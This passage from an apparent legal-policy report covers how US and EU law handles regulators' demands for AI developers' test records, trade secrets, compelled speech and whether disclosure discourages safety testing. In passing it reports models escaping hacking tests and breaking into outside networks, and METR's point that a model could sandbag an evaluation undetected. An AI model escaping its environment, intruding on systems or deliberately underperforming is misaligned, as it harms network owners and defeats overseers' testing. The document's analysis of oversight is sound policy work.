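Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought that publishing it would be a taking, and wanted a lower court to find out how Monsanto had expected the agency to use it internally. The difference between publication and internal use matters for AI records because a subpoena that gives a regulator a confidential copy leaves the secret intact, so it is unlikely to be a taking even on O'Connor's view. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the agency from using the data.

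Tobacco companies did better in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required them to report the additives in each brand, in order of quantity, and allowed the health department to publish the lists. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement, but the judges who agreed on that result gave different reasons. The lead opinion weighed several factors, including the companies' expectations and the effect on their property. Judge Bruce Selya would have treated forced disclosure as a taking without weighing them, because a trade secret is valuable only while its owner can exclude others. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) relies heavily on this view and points out that the tobacco companies won despite working in a closely regulated industry.

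The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has since taken the opposite view on regulated industries. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) concerned an Oregon law that made drug companies report how they set prices and let the state publish some of the information. The court found that companies in such a heavily regulated industry could not reasonably expect their secrets to stay safe from new disclosure rules. Judge Carlos Bea disagreed with the majority about free speech but also rejected the property claim, on the narrower ground that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception.

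xAI replies that pesticides were heavily regulated too, and Monsanto still won for the years in which it had a guarantee. That is a fair criticism of a rule based on regulation alone, but the explicit guarantee did most of the work in Monsanto's case.

PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lose their expectation of secrecy. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reported that in June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

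Another decision makes it harder to predict how the Supreme Court would treat AI. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that the government could not demand part of farmers' raisin crop as a condition of letting them sell the rest. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. Advanced AI models are more like pesticides in that respect, but a developer does not need a government licence to sell a model in the United States.

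### xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, is itself fighting a disclosure law. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind generative AI systems that Californians can use. The summary has to cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how it cleaned them. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 but covers systems released since the start of 2022. It has no exception for trade secrets.

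xAI sued on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". It claimed that California was taking its trade secrets without compensation, forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and using terms too vague to follow. The next day it posted a short summary that, it said, revealed no secrets, but argued that full compliance would require more.

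PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continued. Bernal accepted that xAI could sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. He also acknowledged that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the AI industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets were unique, that they differed meaningfully in size from its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. He doubted that "dataset" was too vague a term, since xAI used it throughout its complaint. Of xAI's three claims, the free-speech claim came closest to succeeding.

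A company is understandably reluctant to describe a secret in a public complaint. But it can ask the court to seal the details, so that reluctance does not fully excuse xAI's vagueness.

The appeal depends partly on how much the summaries have to reveal. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports xAI's argument that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. California answers that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state with a coalition of scholars and civil society groups, points out that developers do not have to release datasets, algorithms or source code, and compares the summary to an ingredient label. That comparison is weakened a little by a case about ingredient lists that tobacco companies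 won in Massachusetts. But Massachusetts wanted the additives in each brand ranked by quantity, which is much closer to a recipe than anything California expressly requires.

Other developers' summaries of their training data weaken xAI's trade secret claim against California's AB2013. OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, such as public material, partner data, user data, and synthetic data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that if California accepts the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that compliance destroys a trade secret. xAI has a better argument about models it released before California passed the law, because it could not have known about the duty to disclose when it assembled the data. Its claim would be much stronger if the state demanded the exact proportion of data from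 each source.

The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November 2026. As of 28 November, it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. The main case is on hold, and developers still have to publish the summaries. A ruling against California could affect other laws that require public reports. It would threaten confidential demands like the FTC's less, because they do not make trade secrets public.

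### Keeping records from the American public

The Trade Secrets Act is one of two federal laws that protect a developer's secrets after an agency has collected them. Under the Act, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Violators lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. As the Supreme Court explained in *Monsanto*, the Act punishes only unauthorised disclosure, so it does not stop an agency from using the information internally. A company cannot sue directly under the Act, but can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing records in violation of it.

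The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades, courts usually required an agency to show that releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much money individual shops had received through the food-stamp programme.

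*Supreme Court Expands Trade Secrets Exemption from FOIA*, an article by the American law firm MBHB, explains that the Court gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning of private or secret. Information qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private and the government promised to do the same, though the Court left open whether the promise is necessary.

The test in *Argus Leader* helps developers that want to keep bad evaluation results from the public. Under the old approach, an appeals court had said that embarrassing publicity was not the kind of competitive harm that justified secrecy. Now a developer can rely mainly on its normal practice of keeping evaluations private. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies may withhold a record only if they can foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. Courts disagree about how much this adds to the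 *Argus Leader* test.

None of this is likely to matter for the FTC's October demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, because the FTC Act separately exempts material the agency obtains by compulsory demand in an investigation of possible violations. The exemption also covers material a company hands over voluntarily in place of such a demand.

States have their own public-records laws. California can usually keep its attorney general's investigative files secret even after an investigation ends. Florida's exemption for criminal investigations applies only while the investigation is active. The OpenAI policies that Florida subpoenaed in April could therefore become public after the case closes, unless another exemption protects them, for instance as trade secrets.

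### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This duty covers trade secrets and source code, and also protects investigations, court proceedings and national security. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement with it.

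The duty of confidentiality does not prevent authorities from warning others about a danger or providing information that criminal law requires. It also allows for the Directive's protection of people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

Anyone living in the EU can request the Commission's documents under a general access law from 2001. The Commission may refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from its cartel investigations would cause such harm. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), however, the Court let the European Medicines Agency release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how release would harm it. A red-team report resembles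 a clinical study report because both record tests of a product's safety. The Commission would have a good argument for withholding a red-team report during an investigation, but a weaker argument for keeping all of it secret years later.

### Secrets in the Commission's file

When the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the developer has a right to see the evidence. Most of the secrets that need protection from it at that stage belong to somebody else. If the Commission accused OpenAI over the July break-in, for example, its file might include Hugging Face's security logs and Anthropic's answers about its own tests. Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's July Regulation set out who could see them:

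1. The Commission can ask the companies that supplied documents to mark their secrets, justify each claim, and provide a redacted version with a short description of what they removed. If a company does not do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
2. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the company one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision to disclose the information, but must wait at least another week before doing so.
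3. After sending its preliminary findings, the Commission gives the accused developer redacted copies of every document they mention. The developer cannot see the file before this point.
4. A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the file without redactions, either electronically or at the Commission's premises. They may not tell the developer what the hidden parts contain. In exceptional cases, the Commission can keep a document from them too.
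5. The outside advisers have a week to ask for a version they can show their client, or for more advisers to be let in. The Commission grants this only if it is indispensable to the defence.

The developer cannot see the Commission's internal documents at any stage. It may use what it does receive only in that case or related cases under the AI Act, so OpenAI could not use Anthropic's answers in a commercial dispute. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the secret documents.

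This system could make it difficult for a developer to defend itself on technical points. If the important evidence is in another company's model logs, the outside expert may understand them but be unable to ask the developer's own engineers about them. The Commission can also provide redacted documents instead of the full file to avoid excessive delay or work.

The Regulation's basic ban on disclosing business secrets, in Article 9(1), applies to information obtained for formal proceedings. Until the Commission opens such proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, Article 78 is the main protection for their answers to its requests.

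Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute thought the draft rules protected companies better than they informed the public. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), he recommended that the Commission publish redacted summaries of its evaluations. He also wanted the rules to explicitly protect the identity of businesses that complain about a model they depend on, since its developer could raise their prices or cut off their access. The final Regulation includes neither. Redacted summaries would be a sensible addition, because the public could learn that a model had failed a safety test without learning how to repeat the attack.

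### Who checks a claim of secrecy

The Court of Justice considered a company's claim of secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her too risky. She asked the credit agency to explain the rating under the EU's data protection law. The agency refused, citing trade secrets.

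The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough. If the agency believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers. Austria could not have a rule that trade secrets always took priority over the right to an explanation.

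The case was about an individual's right to an explanation, not a regulator's demand under the AI Act. Still, it supports the Commission if a developer withholds a training log as a trade secret. The developer should normally show the log to the authority, so that someone outside the company can check the claim, and then argue about who else may see it.

### Keeping dangerous records secure

A record can be dangerous even if it is not commercially valuable. A rival may learn nothing about training from a transcript of a model breaking into a power company's network, but a criminal could use it to repeat the attack. Courts can order compensation for a stolen trade secret, but nobody can retrieve an attack method or a set of weights once it has spread online.

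Regulators have had confidential company documents stolen. In 2016, hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and used unpublished company reports to trade shares. In 2020, hackers took documents about a Covid vaccine from the European Medicines Agency. Some of these later appeared online, and the agency said someone had altered them first.

The July Regulation requires the Commission to check an outside expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and lets it dismiss an expert who does not maintain adequate protection. Neither the Regulation nor Article 78 sets a technical standard for storing weights, such as keeping them on computers without an internet connection.

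Sending copies is usually the best method for emails, reports and most logs. Investigators can search them with their own software, compare them with other companies' records, and keep them as evidence. Hacking transcripts need more care because the Regulation, which requires companies to send documents digitally, treats a file as not received if it contains malware. Developers may have to remove malicious code from some transcripts, and that code could be what investigators most need to see.

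Copies of a model's weights are riskier to hand over, because a thief who got into the regulator's system could take the whole model. Having the copies would let investigators run and modify the model without the developer watching or interfering, but this requires expensive hardware.

Inspecting records on the developer's premises avoids making another copy of them. Investigators can also compare the originals with the files they received and look for gaps. American lawyers in patent cases often examine an opponent's source code similarly, using an offline computer and printing only a few pages. But the developer controls the room and may see which files interest the investigators, and the Commission would often need the company's permission to enter.

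Remote access varies in how much it reveals. An ordinary API shows only how the model responds to questions. METR said its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which Uuk cites, was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing. Access to the model's internal activity makes sandbagging easier to detect, and the weights can stay on the developer's servers. The evaluators still have to trust that the developer has connected them to the right model.

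When investigators work remotely on a developer's systems, the developer also controls their results. In the New York copyright case, OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024 the publishers said that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results on one of the machines, but did not accuse the engineers of doing so deliberately. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the publishers had requested. The publishers recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, they could not reliably use it to show where their articles had been in the training data.

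A regulator can detect later changes to records without taking copies at the start. On the first day of the investigation, it could have the developer send a hash of each log file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Investigators could inspect the logs weeks later and check that they still match the hashes. The hashes would be useless to a thief, but they could not show whether someone had edited a log before the investigation began.

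## Free speech limits on forced reports and hostile investigations

xAI's free-speech claim against California's training-data law relies on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak. Companies have both. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court let a New Hampshire driver cover up the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plates, because the state could not make him display a message he rejected. A developer can use the same right to resist an order to write a safety report. It can seldom use it to withhold a report it has already written, unless officials want the report as a way of punishing the company for its speech.

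### Three levels of review

When Alabama subpoenas OpenAI's existing test logs, it obtains records the company made for its own purposes and does not force the company to say anything new. Courts have long held that everyone has a duty to give the state evidence. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), even journalists had to answer a grand jury's questions about crimes they had learned of from their sources. But when a state orders a new report, officials choose the subject and sometimes the vocabulary, and the company may have to take a position it would rather keep to itself.

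How strongly a state must justify such an order depends on what the report has to contain. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. Under this test, a state may make a business add "purely factual and uncontroversial" information to its commercial speech, which is mostly speech that proposes a sale, if the requirement reasonably serves a purpose such as preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

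Courts apply intermediate review to other rules about commercial speech. The state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance it without burdening more speech than necessary.

Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates what someone says generally faces strict scrutiny. The state must have a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means, and it usually loses. Courts often cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), about a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. It found that the notice would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny.

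A safety report to a regulator fits these categories badly. It is not an advertisement, but it may contain nothing except dry facts.

### Two California laws

In 2024 the same three Ninth Circuit judges heard challenges to two reporting laws on the same day, and Judge Milan Smith wrote both opinions. One of the cases, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to report to California's attorney general twice a year. Each company had to disclose whether and how its terms of service defined six kinds of content, including hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference, and how many posts it had flagged in each category. A company that left out or misrepresented something important could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

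The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* because companies only had to report policies they already had. The appeals court disagreed because the reports were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to write them. The reports would also reveal a company's opinions on political questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. The court rejected the required statistics along with the required definitions because companies had to sort the statistics into the same contested categories. It did not decide whether California could still require companies to report their terms of service and describe in general how they enforced them. In February 2025 the state settled and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

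Nineteen days before *X Corp.*, NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, won a similar ruling in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to assess whether products that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful or potentially harmful content, and then to plan how to reduce the risk. The court held that a business could not make this assessment without first forming an opinion on what content harms children, which is a controversial subject. It also objected that the duty to reduce the risk turned businesses into censors for the state.

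Confidentiality did not save the law requiring businesses to assess harm to children. Unlike AB 587's reports, which were for publication, these assessments went to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential. The Ninth Circuit said the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the forced speech. It accepted that confidentiality might lighten the burden on businesses, but thought it also made the assessments less useful for informing the public. Confidentiality does much more to protect a trade secret than to ease the burden of a forced opinion, which the company has to form and write no matter who reads it.

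The child-safety case over the rest of the Act continued. EPIC, a privacy group that supports the Act, reports in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that a later ruling found some terms too vague but let other parts take effect.

These decisions may not last. Goldman (2024) argued in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* that the Supreme Court was moving towards treating all compelled corporate speech as commercial, which would bring much more of it under *Zauderer*. If Goldman is right, states will find it easier to defend laws requiring reports on AI.

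### A log, a count and an opinion

Suppose California wants three documents from a developer whose models have escaped from hacking tests.

A developer has almost no free-speech objection to handing over the log of a test it has already run, because the state is not making the developer express anything. This is true even though the log may be embarrassing and much of it may be text that a model wrote. The developer would do better to argue that the demand is irrelevant or too broad.

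A statistical report might cover how many times models left their test environment in the past three months, how many outside systems they entered, and when staff noticed. Requiring the report would still compel speech, but of a kind the Ninth Circuit treated as much less troubling. In the child-safety case, the court contrasted the assessments with another California rule that requires large companies to count the privacy requests they receive.

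The developer could still ask for strict scrutiny on the ground that incident reports, like the reports AB 587 required, are not advertisements. That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to tax returns and workplace-accident reports. The Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision also helps the state, since the majority rejected a free-speech challenge to Oregon's drug-price reporting rules.

Much would depend on the categories developers had to report. Whether a model entered a computer without its owner's permission is usually a factual question. But a duty to count "manipulative" or "biased" answers would have the same defect as AB 587, because those labels are often a matter of opinion.

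A written opinion on how the model might cause a catastrophe is the hardest of the three to require, because it is a prediction about a disputed subject and the developer may not think a catastrophe is plausible. But the Ninth Circuit also wrote that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" might be acceptable. The problem in *NetChoice* was that businesses had to assess the risk of children seeing disfavoured speech. A model that breaks into a power company's network is not speaking in any ordinary sense. California would have more trouble requiring developers to assess the risk from what a chatbot might tell people, such as how to make a pathogen.

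Federal law already makes many chemical plants analyse worst-case accidents and file the results with the EPA, so forcing companies to predict disasters is not new. Preventing mass deaths is also among the most compelling interests a state can have. Under strict scrutiny, however, the developer could argue that the state could learn as much from test results without forcing the developer to speculate.

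A state would be on safer legal ground asking which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, what it found, and which safeguards it used. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly take this approach by having developers summarise assessments made under their own published frameworks. This gives the laws only limited protection, since AB 587 also required companies to report on their existing policies. The pending decision on xAI's appeal may clarify which test applies.

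### Demands meant to punish

Even a demand for existing files can violate the First Amendment if officials send it because of something the recipient said. In November 2023, for example, Media Matters, a nonprofit media watchdog, reported that X had shown corporate advertisements beside antisemitic posts. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". Texas and Missouri demanded the group's records, and federal courts blocked both demands.

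In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand with twenty categories of information. It wanted details of the group's editorial methods and all its studies of social-media advertising, with the data and code needed to repeat them. Media Matters sued, and a trial judge blocked the demand in August. In the D.C. Circuit's *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington refused by two votes to one to suspend that order. A target has to show three things:

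1. The First Amendment protects what it said or did.
2. The official response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The speech caused the response.

At that stage the FTC disputed only the third. Even a hostile agency can win on this point by showing that it would have sent the demand anyway.

Nobody at the FTC had admitted to retaliating, so the judges relied on circumstantial evidence. While seeking to become chair, Andrew Ferguson had promised to investigate advertiser boycotts and stand up to "the radical left". He later hired three people who had publicly criticised Media Matters, one of whom had called it "scum of the earth". The FTC issued its demand after a series of lawsuits and investigations over the same article. It left out the legally required description of the suspected violation and supplied one only seven weeks later, after Media Matters had sued.

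Judge Justin Walker dissented. The article was eighteen months old and had not mentioned the FTC, and Walker found no statement about Media Matters by FTC decision-makers before the investigation. The FTC had also sent sixteen other demands in the same inquiry into advertising boycotts. That is good evidence for the agency, since it would not need to question sixteen others to punish one critic. But the FTC never showed that the other demands were as broad.

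According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the FTC withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, saying that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter. The appeals court had not yet ruled on the injunction itself. Media Matters (2026) reported in May that the FTC had also signed a binding agreement never to send it a substantially similar demand. This was a clear win for the group but leaves a weaker precedent, because no court made a final finding that the FTC had retaliated.

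Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the FTC had dropped its demands to two other organisations that had sued it. One was NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. An independent AI evaluator whose published ratings annoy powerful people would be in a similar position.

### How soon a target can go to court

Someone who receives an FTC demand normally has to wait until the agency asks a court to enforce it. This rule would let an agency frighten a critic indefinitely by never going to court. The D.C. Circuit let Media Matters sue early because the group had sworn evidence that it was already being harmed. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its staff had held back from a story about the FTC. The FTC called these harms self-inflicted. The judges had rejected a similar argument in the Texas case, finding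 that Media Matters had "reasonably altered its behavior to avoid creating evidence" it might have to hand over.

Six months later, the Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) adopted similar reasoning for state subpoenas. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a religious group that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The subpoena covered 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of many of the group's donors. The state argued that the subpoena had harmed nobody, because the group did not have to obey until a state court ordered it to.

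The justices unanimously disagreed. A demand for donors' names discourages people from supporting a group as soon as officials make the demand and for as long as it remains outstanding, even if officials promise to keep the names confidential. The group could therefore sue in federal court without waiting for the state court. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was unlawful, and they sent the case back to the lower courts.

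First Choice won on the right to associate with others. The law firm Troutman notes that courts have not settled how the ruling affects challenges based on other rights. The ruling would not automatically let OpenAI bring an ordinary objection to Alabama's subpoena in federal court.

Advocacy groups have since had further successes. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) reported an October court order against West Virginia's attorney general. In November the attorney general dropped a subpoena to an advocacy group's education fund, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *West Virginia attorney general drops subpoena of advocacy group's education fund* (2026).

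### What an AI developer or evaluator would have to prove

A nonprofit evaluator such as METR, which the FTC's investigation reportedly covers, could use these cases more easily than a large developer. If a state demanded the names of its donors, *First Choice* would apply almost directly. If the evaluator criticised a government AI project and an agency then demanded its unpublished studies, the evaluator could follow Media Matters and collect sworn statements from researchers who had stopped working with it. Without such evidence, a federal court might delay hearing its challenge.

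A developer would first have to identify the speech that had angered officials, such as opposing a bill or criticising the president's AI policy. Useful proof of motive would include:

- messages or public statements in which the officials behind the demand complained about that speech;
- a demand that followed soon after the criticism, with no new incident to explain it;
- questions about lobbying or policy papers in an investigation supposedly about security;
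- lighter treatment of companies with similar incidents that had not criticised the government.

OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to make this case against the FTC's October demands. The break-ins give the agency an obvious reason to investigate. Ferguson's remarks about progressives and boycotts do not show hostility to an AI developer. Anthropic's warning to investors about disproportionate scrutiny was a prediction, but a court would want evidence of why officials had singled it out.

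Google would be a useful comparison because it has disclosed a similar incident. If the FTC had sent Google no demand, or a much narrower one, Anthropic could ask the FTC to explain the difference. But even if Anthropic proved retaliation, the FTC could probably still send a narrower demand about the break-ins if it showed that it would have investigated them anyway.

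## Why disclosure might discourage testing

Few of these legal objections would let a large developer permanently withhold an ordinary red-team report from a regulator. But a developer that fears what a report might contain can avoid creating it. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when developers test less, or write less candidly about their tests, because they fear later disclosure. A strong enough effect would make demands for records self-defeating. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that the information developers have limits the value of their transparency.

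### The argument and the objections to it

The argument is that tests create evidence that officials can demand, and that these demands raise the developer's expected losses. Developers foresee this, so they test less or write less down. Each step is plausible but open to a serious objection.

Tests create evidence of what the developer knew, but skipping a test leaves any fault in the model, where users or criminals may find it. Investigators would then have chat logs, testimony from victims, and perhaps staff messages showing that nobody had checked. This reason to test is strong for a released model but much weaker for one used only inside the company.

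Officials can also demand test records, but they never ask for most of them. A large developer runs thousands of tests, and investigations usually start with an incident. The average risk of disclosure may therefore be low. The risk is higher for the tests that matter most, because investigators look for records of serious faults after something goes wrong.

If a model causes harm, an earlier bad test result can show that the developer knowingly took the risk, which may mean higher damages or a larger fine. But failing to test can also bring liability, including fines under the AI Act for developers of the most capable models. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US federal appeals court held that manufacturers must test their products. Courts have not settled how far such duties apply to AI models, but a developer can't assume that ignorance is safe. Ignorance probably protects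 a developer best when nobody expected it to run the test, because a jury can more easily blame a company for skipping a standard check than for failing to invent a new one. Yet many AI dangers come to light only through new tests.

Developers may not foresee all this. The engineers who choose tests may not be thinking about lawyers, and they cannot predict which results an official will want in three years. This objection is weaker now that Alabama has demanded OpenAI's records of staff concerns, which legal departments at other developers have surely noticed. People in the field also take the legal risk seriously. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protections to encourage developers to disclose risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside evaluators if the findings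 stay unpublished. But both suggestions concern sharing results or admitting outsiders, and a developer could be reluctant to do either while testing as much as ever.

If fear of disclosure discourages testing, it would probably affect mostly tests for unusual dangers, because developers need other tests to build and sell their models. Engineers can't tell whether a change in training helped without measuring the result, and business customers want to see scores. A developer has to know whether its model writes good code, but can sell it without knowing whether it would hide mistakes from a supervisor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers benefit from finding worrying uses of their models, because they can act before those uses lead to an incident or a penalty. But it accepts that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress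 tests that reveal weak safeguards.

### What the economic models show

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a seller decides whether to test a product before selling it. They usually start from a result called unraveling, which *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains. If sellers know their products' quality and can prove it for free, the best seller discloses first, then the second best, until only the worst stays silent, so the law does not need to force disclosure. But if sellers have to test to learn the quality, a silent seller may not know it.

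In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied what happens when testing is free. Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe, and worth $100, or faulty, and worth $40. If sellers must disclose whatever they find, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested, so they pay the average of $70. A test would bring the seller either $100 or $40, which also averages $70, so the seller has no reason to test.

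If disclosure is voluntary, every seller has a reason to test, because a good result brings $100 and the seller can hide a bad one. Buyers know this, so they assume a silent seller is hiding a fault and pay only $40. Buyers therefore learn everything under the voluntary rule but may learn nothing under the mandatory one. This conclusion assumes that testing is free, that buyers cannot see whether a seller has tested, that a seller can prove a good result, and that nobody can use the result to improve the product, even though improving the product is one of the main reasons for red-teaming.

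*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) models tests that cost money and can produce useful results. Forced disclosure still reduces testing, but Shavell considers that an improvement when the seller does the testing. If the test in the example cost $10 and had no use except to set the price, every seller under the voluntary rule would still pay for it to avoid suspicion, and the money would be wasted. When a result makes the product more valuable, a seller who has to disclose it can recover the cost of the test through a higher price. Shavell found that buyers, not sellers, may need a right to silence, as when a mining company has surveyed land it hopes to buy. An AI developer is a seller, so this model supports making it disclose.

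According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017), Shavell's result also requires that the seller have all the bargaining power and know no more than the buyer before the test. Bar-Gill and Porat drop the second assumption. They imagine a homeowner who suspects, after ten years in the house, that underground water threatens the foundations. She would have to disclose a surveyor's report, but if she doesn't hire a surveyor, buyers will treat her house much like any other untested one. Forced disclosure can therefore discourage testing by the sellers who most need it.

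AI developers are often in the homeowner's position, because their staff watch a model throughout training and may suspect a fault before anyone tests for it. For example, an OpenAI team saw early signs before the July break-in. Mandatory disclosure is still the better rule in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, because a buyer cannot repair damage that the seller hides. But voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can make improvements before the sale, as an AI developer can.

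The model closest to product safety is Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product is likely to cause. Write π(h) for the firm's profit when consumers expect harm h, and E for an average over all possible levels of harm. The value of learning the risk is then:

- under mandatory disclosure, E[π(h)] − π(E[h]);
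- under voluntary disclosure, E[max(π(h), π(s))] − π(s), where s is the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm.

Consumers cannot tell which silent firms are ignorant and which are hiding bad results, so they expect a silent firm's product to be more harmful than average. Testing is worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure because the firm can keep quiet about a bad result, and because consumers' suspicion lowers its profit if it does not test. More firms therefore test under the voluntary rule, and consumers hear more good news but less bad news. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better for society. They also show that under mandatory disclosure, if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a firm gains only half of what its information is worth to society, so it tests too little.

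These results assume that consumers draw sensible conclusions from a firm's silence and that the state can discover what the firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell justify the second assumption partly by the state's power to issue subpoenas. Two other assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that a firm must choose how carefully to make its product before it learns the risk, so it cannot test the product and then fix it. The second is that bad news reduces the firm's sales but does not lead to lawsuits. When Polinsky and Shavell add liability for negligence, every firm takes enough care to avoid it, and the comparison between the two rules stays the same. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the two rules have the same effect, because consumers expect compensation and do not need to know the risk.

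Polinsky and Shavell also point out that the problem would disappear if the state could perfectly control how much firms test. Real rules are much cruder. For example, American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one.

AI developers can keep most results from the public but have to produce them if an official asks. Bar-Gill and Porat note that a right to silence is worth little if a buyer can ask a direct question and the law requires a truthful answer. A subpoena has much the same effect, although a developer may never receive one.

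*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that may be caught and fined for hiding a bad test result. Stricter enforcement reduces hiding, but it also reduces testing, including tests whose results the firm would have reported honestly. This is partly because the public trusts a silent firm more after inspectors have searched it and found nothing, so the firm loses less by not testing. The best policy may therefore tolerate some hiding. The fine in this model punishes only concealment, but an AI developer may also fear punishment for the fault it found.

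A firm may test less if a regulator will see the results, even when testing is free. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a regulator that has a higher safety standard than the firm but initially favours leaving the product on sale. If the regulator sees every result, the firm may stop testing early, because mildly worrying evidence could lead to a ban that the firm thinks unjustified. In private, it would keep testing and would withdraw the product itself if the results were bad enough. Hidden testing leaves both sides better off when their standards are far apart, but if the standards are close, the firm would test just as much in public, and secrecy only helps it mislead the regulator.

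### A numerical example

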